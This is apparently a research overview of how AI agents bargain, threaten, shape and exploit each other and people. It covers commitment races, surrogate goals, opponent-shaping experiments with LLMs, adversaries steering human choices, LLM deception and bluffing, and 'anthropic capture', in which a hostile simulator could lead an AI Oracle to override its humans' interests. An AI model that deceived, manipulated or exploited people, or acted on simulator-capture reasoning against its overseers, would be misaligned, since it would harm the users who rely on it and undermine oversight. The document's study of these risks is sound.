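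Kokotajlo considers the objection that damaging fights over threats are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI can bind itself by changing its own code, which people can't do, and that some AIs may be too powerful for anyone to retaliate against. A second objection is that an advanced AI would see the danger, but an AI has an incentive to commit early, when it may not yet be wise enough to see it. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big, and he doesn't argue that disastrous commitments are the default outcome.

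*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent AI could resist such influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now defends the narrower claim that the proposed method could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

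### Refusing threats

Someone who expects a target to refuse, and who would lose by carrying out a threat, has no reason to make it. This suggests a simple policy for the target, which is to ignore all threats and make sure everyone knows it.

An agent that refuses every threat can still lose when a threat is carried out. Suppose the target loses 30 by giving in to a typical threat, and 100 if it refuses and the other side carries out the threat. An agent that always gives in may be threatened in every encounter and lose 30 each time. In that case, always refusing is the better policy if the agent is threatened anyway, and loses 100, in fewer than 30% of encounters.

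To follow the policy, an agent has to recognise threats. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished threats from warnings in 1984. If I say that I will do something unless you comply, I am giving a warning if doing it would be worse for you but not for me, and making a threat if it would be worse for both of us. For example, a supplier gives a warning if it says it will sell its stock elsewhere at the same price unless a buyer agrees to its terms, and makes a threat if it says it will burn the stock.

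An offer differs from both because it adds an option and leaves the target no worse off if it refuses. To tell whether a proposal is an offer, the target must know what the other side would have done anyway, which the other side may have reason to hide. A rival who proposes to cancel an advertising campaign for a fee is making an offer if the campaign would have run anyway, and a threat if the rival planned it only to collect the fee.

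By Parfit's definition, the responder that refuses anything below 40 in the ultimatum game is also making a threat, since a refusal leaves both players with nothing. A proposer that ignores all threats would still offer the responder 1. So a policy of ignoring threats can't settle how to divide a gain without some idea of what each side is entitled to.

Parfit also described a case where the policy fails. Two people share a desert island, and one forces the other to work by threatening to blow up the island. The worker becomes someone who ignores threats, and the slavery ends because the other person can see this. Then the owner of the bomb momentarily forgets about the change and demands a coconut under the same threat. The worker refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the worker to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it at that moment. One could reply that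 the disposition ended the slavery only because it made no exception for cases like this.

Forgetfulness rarely causes refusal to fail as a deterrent. The commitment race is a more common cause, because the threatener may have committed before it knew anything about its target. Committing may have been a reasonable gamble if it expected most agents to give in, but a target's refusal then comes too late to deter it. Refusal works best against threateners that learn about their targets before committing, which the race gives them a reason not to do.

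Two agents that both refuse to yield can also do each other great harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) proposes a way to limit the damage. Its example is four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player defects alone. Over the four rounds, each player earns 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. If the other player insists on defecting in one round while you cooperate in all four, you get 9 and it gets 14. Accepting would earn you 1 more than mutual defection would, but Yudkowsky argues that you should refuse, because otherwise everyone who can read your code will propose the same terms.

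Now suppose the other player sincerely believes that a fair result gives you 11 and itself 13. You could settle for a worse outcome that gives you 10 and the other player 11. Neither of you then gains by pretending to have a different idea of fairness, because the other player gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with you, and you get less than the 11 you would have had by agreeing with it. Both of you still do better than the 8 you would each get from a complete breakdown.

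Randomising has a similar effect in the ultimatum game. A responder that considers 50 fair can accept an offer of 40 with probability 0.83. The proposer then averages 0.83 × 60 = 49.8, slightly less than it would get from an even split, and the responder averages about 33 instead of the nothing it would get by rejecting. If the offer is 1, accepting half the time keeps the proposer's average at 49.5.

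The responder can set these probabilities only if it knows what the proposer stands to gain, and the two sides still lose something whenever they disagree. The method also doesn't determine whose idea of fairness prevails. A proposer could apply the same logic to responders by adopting a policy of walking away from any that don't consider 60 to 40 fair, in the hope of changing their minds.

### Making threats less harmful

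Another approach, called surrogate goals, is to reduce the damage threats do when someone carries them out, rather than to prevent the threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless it leaves the local market. Bob can protect himself by giving his agent a surrogate goal, so that it cares as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same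 and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $500 and earn Alice $500, that the advertisements would cost him $1,000, that carrying out either threat would cost Alice $100, and that his agent gives in to either threat 60% of the time. Alice averages 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 100 = $260 with either threat. Bob's average loss is 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 1,000 = $700 if she threatens him with advertisements, and 0.6 × 500 = $300 if she threatens to burn money. The surrogate goal therefore saves Bob an average of $400 at no cost to Alice, so she has no reason to resist it, whereas she would have a reason to resist if his agent refused all threats. But Bob still loses an average of $300, so a surrogate goal makes exploitation less destructive without preventing it.

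The agent must give in to the new threat as often as it would have given in to the old one, and Alice must believe that it will. If she doubts this, she will go back to the old threat of advertisements. Even if she is convinced, she has no reason to switch, because the two threats are worth the same to her. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one.

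Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory, and in the matching version it threatens to burn its own money instead. They ran each scenario 20 times and compared how often the model gave in to each threat.

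Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked best. A three-step method was a close second. The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where someone might burn money for reasons unrelated to a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and newer ones may need less help. A more important limit is that the experiments tested only the target, with no Alice who had to decide whether to trust the surrogate goal and change her threat.

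Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another kind, in which the parties agree in advance on what to do if bargaining fails. Suppose one AI demands 50% of the influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. Without agreeing on what is fair, both could keep their demands but add a clause that, if the other side has a similar clause, a failed negotiation leads to a struggle for control without the device.

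An agent might still decline if it worries that the other side will demand more once conflict is less harmful, or that agents that stay out of the arrangement will bargain harder against those that join. The parties might also disagree about which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, gave conditions under which each agent prefers to take part and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. Their result assumes that the agents commit independently, that each can verify how the others' programs would have responded to different commitments, and that agents don't expect those that opt out to bargain harder as a result.

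Finding a safe improvement can be difficult. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied commitments that the other side can check by watching the game, such as a promise never to use a certain action. For some settings they found efficient ways to tell whether a safe improvement exists, but for others they proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

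Agents may also have to adopt surrogate goals before they make any other bargaining commitments. If an AI sets its demands after it knows that a failed negotiation will do it little harm, it has less reason to keep them modest, and its counterpart may refuse to cooperate. A hasty commitment could therefore prevent an agent from using a surrogate goal, as well as start the conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI that must never change its values without human approval. If a war had killed all the humans, that AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

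The centre expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. In April 2026 it reported that the models it had tried were mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test whether a model recommends commitments that would make such improvements impossible later.

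## Experiments on exploiting agents that learn and model others

An extortioner can lead a learning target into full cooperation without knowing how the target learns. In opponent shaping, the exploiter goes further and predicts how its actions will change what the target learns, then picks actions that lead the target to learn something useful to the exploiter.

### How opponent shaping works

In reinforcement learning, a program's behaviour depends on numerical parameters, which the program shifts after each batch of experience in the direction that raises its reward. A naive learner does this as if the other agents were a fixed part of its surroundings. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that drops this assumption.

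Let a be the shaper's parameter, b the target's, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A naive target is about to change b by η · ∂V₂/∂b, where η is the size of its learning step. The shaper therefore tries to raise the payoff it will get after that step, and takes into account that its own parameter affects which way the target moves. It changes a in proportion to

∂V₁/∂a + η · (∂V₁/∂b) · (∂²V₂/∂a∂b).

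A naive learner would use only the first term. In the second, ∂V₁/∂b is what the shaper gains if the target's parameter rises, and ∂²V₂/∂a∂b is how much a change in the shaper's parameter strengthens the target's incentive to raise its own.

Suppose an employer pays a worker a share s of what the worker produces. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which produces e and lowers the worker's payoff by 0.3e. The employer's payoff is (1 − s)e and the worker's is (s − 0.3)e. A naive employer treats the worker's effort as fixed, so it always cuts the share. Once the share drops below 0.3, the worker learns to stop working and the employer gets nothing.

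For a shaping employer, the formula gives −e + η(1 − s). When η = 1 and the share s is 0.4, an effort e of 0.2 gives −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, so the employer raises the share to teach the worker to work harder. An effort of 0.8 gives −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, so the employer starts to cut the share.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two naive learners usually learned to defect, while two LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat and cooperated. A LOLA learner earned more than a naive one. More elaborate learners that tried to shape a LOLA learner gained nothing by it. So shaping can support cooperation as well as exploitation, depending partly on whether both sides do it.

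Basic LOLA needs the target's parameters, though Foerster and colleagues also got cooperation from agents that had to estimate those parameters from behaviour. It looks only one learning step ahead and assumes that the target is naive, an assumption that is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each learner assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. As a result, two LOLA learners can drift away from an outcome that would otherwise be stable.

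### Language models that shape each other

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied shaping to language models with a method that doesn't use the target's parameters or learning rule. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They played simple games in episodes of 20 rounds, answering with a single word or letter each round. The target updated its parameters after every episode to earn more in the next one. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated its parameters only after five episodes, to maximise its total over all of them. It could therefore learn to give up points early if this changed the target's later behaviour in the shaper's favour.

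After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The target was therefore cooperating with a partner that almost always defected. The target could have scored at least 1 per round by always defecting. An extortioner can't push a target's score that low, because the target's surplus over mutual defection rises and falls with the extortioner's.

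The shaper cut its cooperation sharply at first, held it at a level that kept the target cooperating, and then slowly reduced it almost to nothing. Against targets that began by defecting more, it cooperated for longer before exploiting them.

The shaper had more information than its target. To test whether this explained its success, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a count of outcomes within the current episode. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both still scored 1. In Chicken, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 in one set of runs and 1.00 in another where the other player's moves had different labels. This suggests that the players' initial habits decided the result. The extra information alone therefore doesn't explain the shaper's success.

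In the stag hunt, players who hunt stag together get 4 each, but one who hunts it alone gets nothing. Ordinary learners mostly ended up hunting hare, which is safer but yields less. The shaper led its partner to the better outcome in every run, and it exploited nobody by the working definition.

These effects are large, but they come from one small model choosing between two moves. A more capable target might detect that it is scoring less than constant defection would guarantee.

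### Shaping beliefs

An agent can also steer what others believe about it. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) studies games in which each player has a hidden role. In Avalon, two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players, who don't know who the spies are.

A loyal player initially gives each of the other four a 50% chance of being a spy. If spies approve a certain team 90% of the time and loyal players 60% of the time, Bayesian updating raises this chance to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 60% for a player who approves the team and lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) = 20% for one who rejects it. A spy may therefore benefit from rejecting a team it wants approved.

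The program of Sane and colleagues estimates these beliefs, calculates how they would change over the next few moves, and uses a separate learned component to score how much the resulting beliefs would help it. It then adjusts its behaviour to produce beliefs that help it more. Nobody tells it to deceive, and it can learn to reveal its role when it would gain from being recognised, for instance by an ally.

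In Avalon, ordinary reinforcement learning won 34% of games, and the best version of belief shaping, which estimated each observer's point of view separately, won 56%. A program with a built-in reward for hiding its role won 24%, though its results varied a lot between runs. In Rescue-the-General, a game where one side hunts a general and the other tries to save him, the win rate rose from 10% to 21% with belief shaping, but the second figure's standard error of 14 percentage points is too large to count this as an improvement. Looking five moves ahead instead of three cut the win rate to 7%, perhaps because errors in the estimated beliefs build up. In a third game, where players collect coins and their roles keep changing, any gain was also within the noise.

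The shaper's opponents had trained alongside it, so these results don't show how well it would do against strangers.

### People as targets

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried a related approach on people. They fitted a neural network to volunteers' choices in a task, so that the network imitated how people respond to rewards and events. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against the network, which allowed far more training rounds than were possible with real people. Finally, they used the adversary on new participants.

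In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two options, and before each choice the adversary decided which options would pay. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both options overall, but participants still picked the option it favoured about 70% of the time. The adversary did this largely through timing, rewarding the favoured option when this would keep people choosing it and assigning the other option's rewards when they were unlikely to pick it.

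In the second task, people had to press a key when one symbol appeared and not press it when another did. The adversary chose the order of the symbols, which led people to make about a quarter more errors than with a random order.

In the third task, the participant invested money with the adversary, the investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary had learned to maximise its own earnings and another to make both sides' earnings equal. Each moved the outcome towards its goal. The first adversary is the clearest case of exploitation, since it gained money at the participant's expense. The other two tasks mainly show that a program can steer people's choices.

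The adversary had a model of people in general, because the network had learned from other people. It also modelled its current target by continually updating the network's state with that participant's choices, and it timed its next move accordingly. A fixed schedule of rewards that worked equally well on everyone would not count as exploitation by modelling.

The tasks were short and artificial, and the adversary controlled everything the participants saw. People dealing with a salesperson or a chatbot can usually leave or ask someone else for advice.

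### When one agent reasons more deeply

Agents that model each other can differ in how many steps they reason. A seller may infer what a buyer likes from what the buyer picks. A buyer who reasons one step further knows that the seller does this and picks accordingly. In 2023 Nitay Alon and colleagues studied simulated buyers and sellers of this kind and found that deception appeared even though the buyers were only trying to maximise their own reward.

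Suppose a buyer values an apple at 10 and an orange at 7. The buyer first takes one of them for free while a seller of apples watches, and later buys two apples. A seller that assumes the first choice shows the buyer's true preference charges 9 for an apple if the buyer took the apple, and 6 if the buyer took the orange. An honest buyer takes the apple and ends up with 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. A buyer that takes the orange to mislead the seller ends up with 7 + 4 + 4 = 15, because it loses 3 on the first choice but saves 3 on each apple it buys.

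A seller that reasons one step further expects this trick and gives little weight to the first choice. But then an honest buyer can no longer show its preferences through its choice, so sellers' scepticism may leave both sides worse off.

The seller can't always reason one step further, because every real agent reasons only a limited number of steps. If the seller's model doesn't include buyers that hide their preferences, Bayesian updating won't help, since it only moves probability between the kinds of buyer in the model. The seller may even become more confident in a wrong conclusion.

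In a second paper (2024), Alon and colleagues proposed a defence that doesn't require the weaker agent to understand the deception. The agent checks whether the other side's behaviour and its own earnings are consistent with its best model's predictions. If they aren't, it stops relying on the model and switches to a protective policy, such as refusing all further offers. For example, if a model predicts that a buyer will accept about half of 100 offers, the typical deviation from 50 is about 5, so a buyer that accepts 80 almost certainly doesn't fit the model.

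In their simulations this led to fairer divisions and less exploitation. A deceiver that knew about the check had to keep its behaviour close to what the weaker agent expected, which limited how much it could take. An agent using this defence can also punish a harmless stranger who behaves unusually. A stricter check catches more deceivers but causes more false alarms.

### Language models that read and predict opponents

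A program's code is the most direct evidence of what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right for 88% of strategies when their names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced by a meaningless string. So it probably relied on the code's logic and not just on recognising famous strategies. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

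Each answer was a yes or no about one very trusting opponent. An exploiter usually needs to know much more, including how the target would respond to attempts to exploit it.

In a second experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program to play against the other's. The programs could read each other's code as they played, and the agents rewrote them up to nine times after seeing the results. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead. Yet they didn't substantially outperform their opponents, and even the cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to them. The cooperative agents often added defences against what they had seen in their opponents' code.

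Both sides could read all of each other's code, which helps a defender as much as an exploiter. The result may not hold if only one side's code is visible.

Agents that can't read an opponent's code have to infer its strategy from its moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and collected almost 32,000 explanations that language models gave for their moves. The models often tried to identify their opponent's strategy. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this hurt their results. These were small models from 2025 or earlier.

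Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, had GPT-4o build a diagram of how an opponent's decisions depended on what it had seen. In a game where players try to guess 80% of the group's average number, this reduced the error in predicting opponents from 43% to 25% and raised the win rate from 4% to 61%. The diagram and its stored examples also helped other models, raising the win rate of Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, from 7% to 31%. One agent could therefore study a target and pass on what it learned to another that couldn't have worked it out alone.

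But better prediction may not account for all of the gain. One addition to the method lowered the prediction error only from 30.4% to 27.1%, while the win rate rose from 19% to 51%, so it may have improved the agent's play in other ways.

#### Bluffing on the strength of a model

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three Claude agents play 100 hands of poker in each of 20 sessions. In half the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. In these notes they first described each other, then made predictions, and eventually remarked on what an opponent thought of them.

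All the agents sometimes bluffed, but only those with notes bluffed because they expected a particular opponent to fold. They did this in 18.2% of hands when they also had a guide to poker strategy, and in 11.6% when they had only notes. One agent noted that an opponent folded to aggression late in a hand, then raised three times with a weak hand until that opponent folded.

Of 56 descriptions of opponents in the agents' notes, 55.4% were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the others, which is not significantly better than chance. The stronger descriptions did tend to be about opponents who were unusual. All three players were copies of the same model, so there may have been few real differences to find.

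#### Good play without a good model

A player can also win without knowing what its opponent thinks. Xie, Zhao and Wilson tested this with a game of hide-and-seek in *Beyond Successful Play* (October 2026). In each round, both players choose one of two places, and the seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't. The opponents were programs with known rules, and some of these programs built models of the other player. The researchers could therefore compare a language model's predictions with what the opponent believed and was likely to do.

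After training on examples of good moves, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, raised its score as a seeker from −13.5 to +2.3 per 50-round match against an opponent that models how the other player learns. In a separate test, a model trained in a similar way predicted the opponent's moves worse than always answering "50%". A seeker can score well despite poor probability estimates because it only needs to know which place is more likely, so estimates of 55% and 95% lead to the same choice.

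GPT-5.4 chose the best available action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it had to estimate what the opponent expected it to do. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's actual belief, it did so in 96.3% of the same decisions. Newer models may be better at estimating what an opponent expects. A simple rule could have turned the correct belief into a good choice, so the higher score isn't evidence of deep reasoning about minds.

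A target loses the same amount whether the exploiter understands it or has only found a habit that works, but the difference matters when the target changes. Another version of Qwen, trained with reinforcement learning, scored between 33 and 38 points per match against an opponent that repeats a winning move and switches after a loss, but 1 point or less against the opponent that modelled its learning. It also lost to GPT-5.4.

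### Why exploitation exposes the exploiter

To exploit an opponent's habit, a player has to give up a strategy that is safe against everyone. In the number game, the first player raised its average from −0.8 to −0.2 a round by always guessing 7 against an opponent that favours that number. But if the opponent stops picking 7, the first player loses every round and averages −1.

The first player can compromise by guessing 7 with probability w and otherwise guessing at random. If the model is right, the average is −0.8 + 0.6w. If the opponent now avoids 7, it is −0.8 − 0.2w. Whatever the value of w, this does better on average than always guessing at random only if the model has more than a one in four chance of being right.

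The second player could also pick 7 too often on purpose, to lure the first player into guessing it. While the first player guesses at random, this doesn't reduce the second player's chance of winning. Once the first player notices the habit and starts guessing 7, the second player switches to other numbers and wins every round. Poker researchers call this the "get taught and exploited" problem.

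In 2007, Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a way to limit the risk of relying on a model to exploit an opponent. They designed their poker program for an opponent that follows the model with some probability and otherwise plays whatever would hurt the program most. The higher the probability, the more the program exploits the opponent and the more it risks. They found that in poker, giving up a little of the possible gain could remove much of the risk.

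Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2012 that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking its own guaranteed average result. The opponent must make what they call gifts, which are mistakes that lower its average result even against an equilibrium strategy. In Kuhn poker, a simple game with three cards, calling a bet with the lowest card is such a mistake, because the caller is certain to lose 2 chips instead of 1. A player who has received gifts can risk up to their total value on exploiting the opponent. If the attempt fails completely, the player still does at least as well on average as the equilibrium guarantees. Winnings from lucky cards don't count as gifts, since bad luck could just as easily follow.

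In experiments with Kuhn poker, safe exploitation methods earned more than equilibrium strategies. They also did better than an unrestricted best response against strong opponents that changed their play. No safe exploitation is possible in the number game, because every choice by the second player does equally well against random guessing, so no choice gives the guesser an extra gain.

The poker agents in Lin and Hou's experiment had no such protection. Those with notes and the strategy guide followed a standard, cautious style in their opening decisions 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those with the guide alone. The notes that led them to depart from it more often were barely better than chance. The gap between the richest and poorest player at the end was larger on average in the sessions with notes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Caen and colleagues' adaptive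 poker program ran the same risk, and it did worse than the equilibrium player against one opponent.

### The access that exploiters had

Most of these exploiters had advantages that would be hard to get outside these experiments. Basic LOLA reads the target's parameters, and the programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games receive the opponent's code. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each shaper on the same learner it had trained with, over many repetitions of a game whose payoffs both sides knew. Xie and colleagues used opponents that followed fixed rules, although some adapted their moves.

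A real exploiter might have only a short record of the target's behaviour and one chance to exploit it. Shaping also requires a target that keeps learning from its encounters with the exploiter. A language model could adapt within a conversation with the exploiter, but what it learned there would not change its parameters unless its developers trained it on that conversation.

On the other hand, real agents can do much more than choose between two moves. They can make promises, ask questions and explain themselves. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that this could make shaping either stronger or weaker, and their experiments can't show which.

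## How the belief that one may be simulated could be used against an agent

The exploiters in those experiments all dealt with their targets directly. Anthropic capture, in which the target believes that it is probably in the exploiter's simulation, needs no contact. The argument that it could work has five steps:

1. A distant agent can run many simulations of situations like the target's.
2. The target can't tell whether it is in one of them or in base reality.
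3. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation, because simulated agents outnumber the real one.
4. Its goals, or the answers it gives, depend on what causes its inputs.
5. It therefore does what it thinks the simulator wants.

The EA Forum's entry on anthropic capture describes it as a way to control an AI, but a hostile agent could use the same steps against an AI that people rely on.

### The Oracle's reasoning

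Matolcsi's Oracle, which people ask about war with the aliens, goes through all five steps. In the first three, it reasons that simulating its situation would take few resources, so it is probably simulated. It has never seen simulators interfere with its world, but it reasons that they might wait until after it has answered.

The Oracle then asks why anyone would simulate it. A natural reason is to influence Oracles in base reality that reason in this way. Simulators could do this by following the rule that a simulated Oracle later sees the President disapprove if its answer leads to war and approve if its answer leads to surrender. The Oracle expects the simulators to favour the aliens because it estimates that human values are unusual among civilisations and the aliens' values more typical.

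The humans asked the Oracle what it will observe, so its answer depends on what causes its inputs. In base reality the President's approval depends on how things turn out, whereas in a simulation it depends on the simulators' rule.

Suppose the Oracle is 99% sure that it is in such a simulation. It thinks that 80% of simulators favour the aliens and that the rest apply the opposite rule. It expects that in base reality the President would approve of war with probability 95% and of surrender with probability 10%. Its forecast for war is then 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.2, or about 21%, and its forecast for surrender is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.8, or about 79%. Even if only 51% of simulators favoured the aliens, the forecast for surrender would be slightly higher than the one for war. So once the Oracle is nearly certain that simulators control what it sees, it can rate surrender above war while knowing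 little about them.

In Matolcsi's story, the humans have evidence that the Oracle lacks. A farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate a farmer's whole life just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but it thinks the farmer is only a sentence in its input. People could therefore accept all of the Oracle's reasoning and still have good grounds to reject its answer.

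The same method could influence many other decisions. Matolcsi points out that all possible simulators share an interest in the humans handing power to an AI that works out what simulators tend to value and serves those values.

### When the attack should succeed

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article on Arbital, gives three conditions under which the attack should succeed by default:

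- The AI reasons about what causes its inputs, and treats itself as part of the world that it is reasoning about.
- It thinks that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care about what happens in its part of the universe. An agent with a logical decision theory chooses as if it were settling the result of its reasoning everywhere, including in other agents' models of it.
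- Someone can redirect its preferences by changing what it believes about its environment.

An AI might aim to do what its programmers really want, and identify the programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If it decides that it is in a simulation, the programmers it cares about are part of that simulation, and the simulator can make them want anything.

Yudkowsky suggests that some check should work through a direct input, such as a switch that people can press regardless of what the AI believes about its environment. But this helps only if people notice the error in time. In the Oracle's case, the evidence would arrive ten years after the humans had given up their territory.

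A model that only predicts data may also be vulnerable, depending on what it treats as the source of the data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) compares this source to a camera. If a model has learned that its data comes from a particular physical camera, it predicts what that camera will record, regardless of what a simulated camera would show. If it instead searches over every process that could have produced its data, those processes will include simulators. The version of the argument based on simplicity-weighted priors starts from such a search.

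Users can make a model that believes it may be simulated more suspicious by asking about unlikely events. Suppose the model assigns a one in a million chance to being in a simulation whose operators will show it whatever its users specify. The users then ask what would follow an event that has a one in a billion chance of happening in base reality. After a Bayesian update on that event, the model considers the simulation about 1,000 times as likely as base reality. Adding details to the request doesn't help, because a simulator could produce those too. Users can avoid the problem by asking only about likely events, but this limits what they can learn from the model.

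### Doubt about one's own location

An agent can know everything about the world and still not know which of several identical agents it is. People sometimes reject the idea that they might be simulated because they think a simulation couldn't be conscious. Kovarik and colleagues argue that AI agents have less reason to dismiss it, because they run on a computer whether or not they are in a simulation. Developers also routinely test such agents in ways the agents can't distinguish from real use.

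Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes a case where this kind of doubt gives someone a reason to surrender. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from philosophers who never lie. The message says that they have created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, that the duplicate is reading the same message, and that they will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should give equal credence to being himself and being the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

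To support the equal split, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. In one version, only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes should still give heads a 10% chance, because someone would wake with the same experiences either way.

In the other version, both wake whatever the coin does. Someone who wakes and then learns "either I am Al and it landed heads, or I am the duplicate and it landed tails" has the same evidence as the person who wakes in the first version, so should again give heads 10%. Someone who instead learns "I am Al" should also give heads 10%, because the coin had no effect on the duplication. Both results can hold only if "I am Al and it landed tails" is exactly as likely as "I am the duplicate and it landed tails". The same goes for heads,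 so the waker should divide their credence equally between being Al and being the duplicate. Critics have replied that the argument is circular, because the 10% figure in the version where only one person wakes already assumes that the waker is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

Dr. Evil knows that the duplicate exists, but the target of anthropic capture can only suspect that the simulations exist. Elga's principle is a rule for dividing credence among indistinguishable agents within one possible world, so it doesn't cover the target's uncertainty. Elga calls it absurd to extend the principle to agents in different possible worlds.

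### Two rules for counting copies

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a fair coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the closed box. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes only that box.

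An agent facing the boxes may therefore be in the simulation. A rule called halfing gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, then splits the 1/2 for tails equally between the real agent and the simulated one, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being simulated. Another rule, called thirding, gives equal weight to the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails and the simulated agent after tails, so the chance is 1/3.

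The choice of rule doesn't matter much here. If the agent is simulated, taking only the closed box adds $1,000,000 to the real agent's payoff. If the agent is real, it costs $1,000. With a 1/4 chance of being simulated, taking one box is better by 0.25 × $1,000,000 − 0.75 × $1,000 = $249,250 on average. This assumes that a simulated agent cares about the real agent's payoff. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) notes that the simulated agent would probably stop existing soon after it chose.

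With a million copies, the choice of rule can determine the answer. Suppose a target has a credence of 0.001 that an exploiter exists and runs a million simulations of the target's situation. There is one real agent in this situation whether or not the exploiter exists.

Suppose the target weights each possible world by multiplying its probability by the number of copies of the target it contains. The world without an exploiter then has a weight of 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The world with one has a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,001 = 1,000.001, of which the simulated copies account for 1,000. The target's probability of being simulated is therefore 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

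If the target first divides its credence between the worlds, it assigns only 0.001 to the exploiter's world, however many copies that world contains. Almost all of that goes to the simulated copies, so the probability of being simulated is just under 0.001. An agent following this rule could mostly ignore the exploiter, while an agent following the other rule would be almost certain that it was in the exploiter's power.

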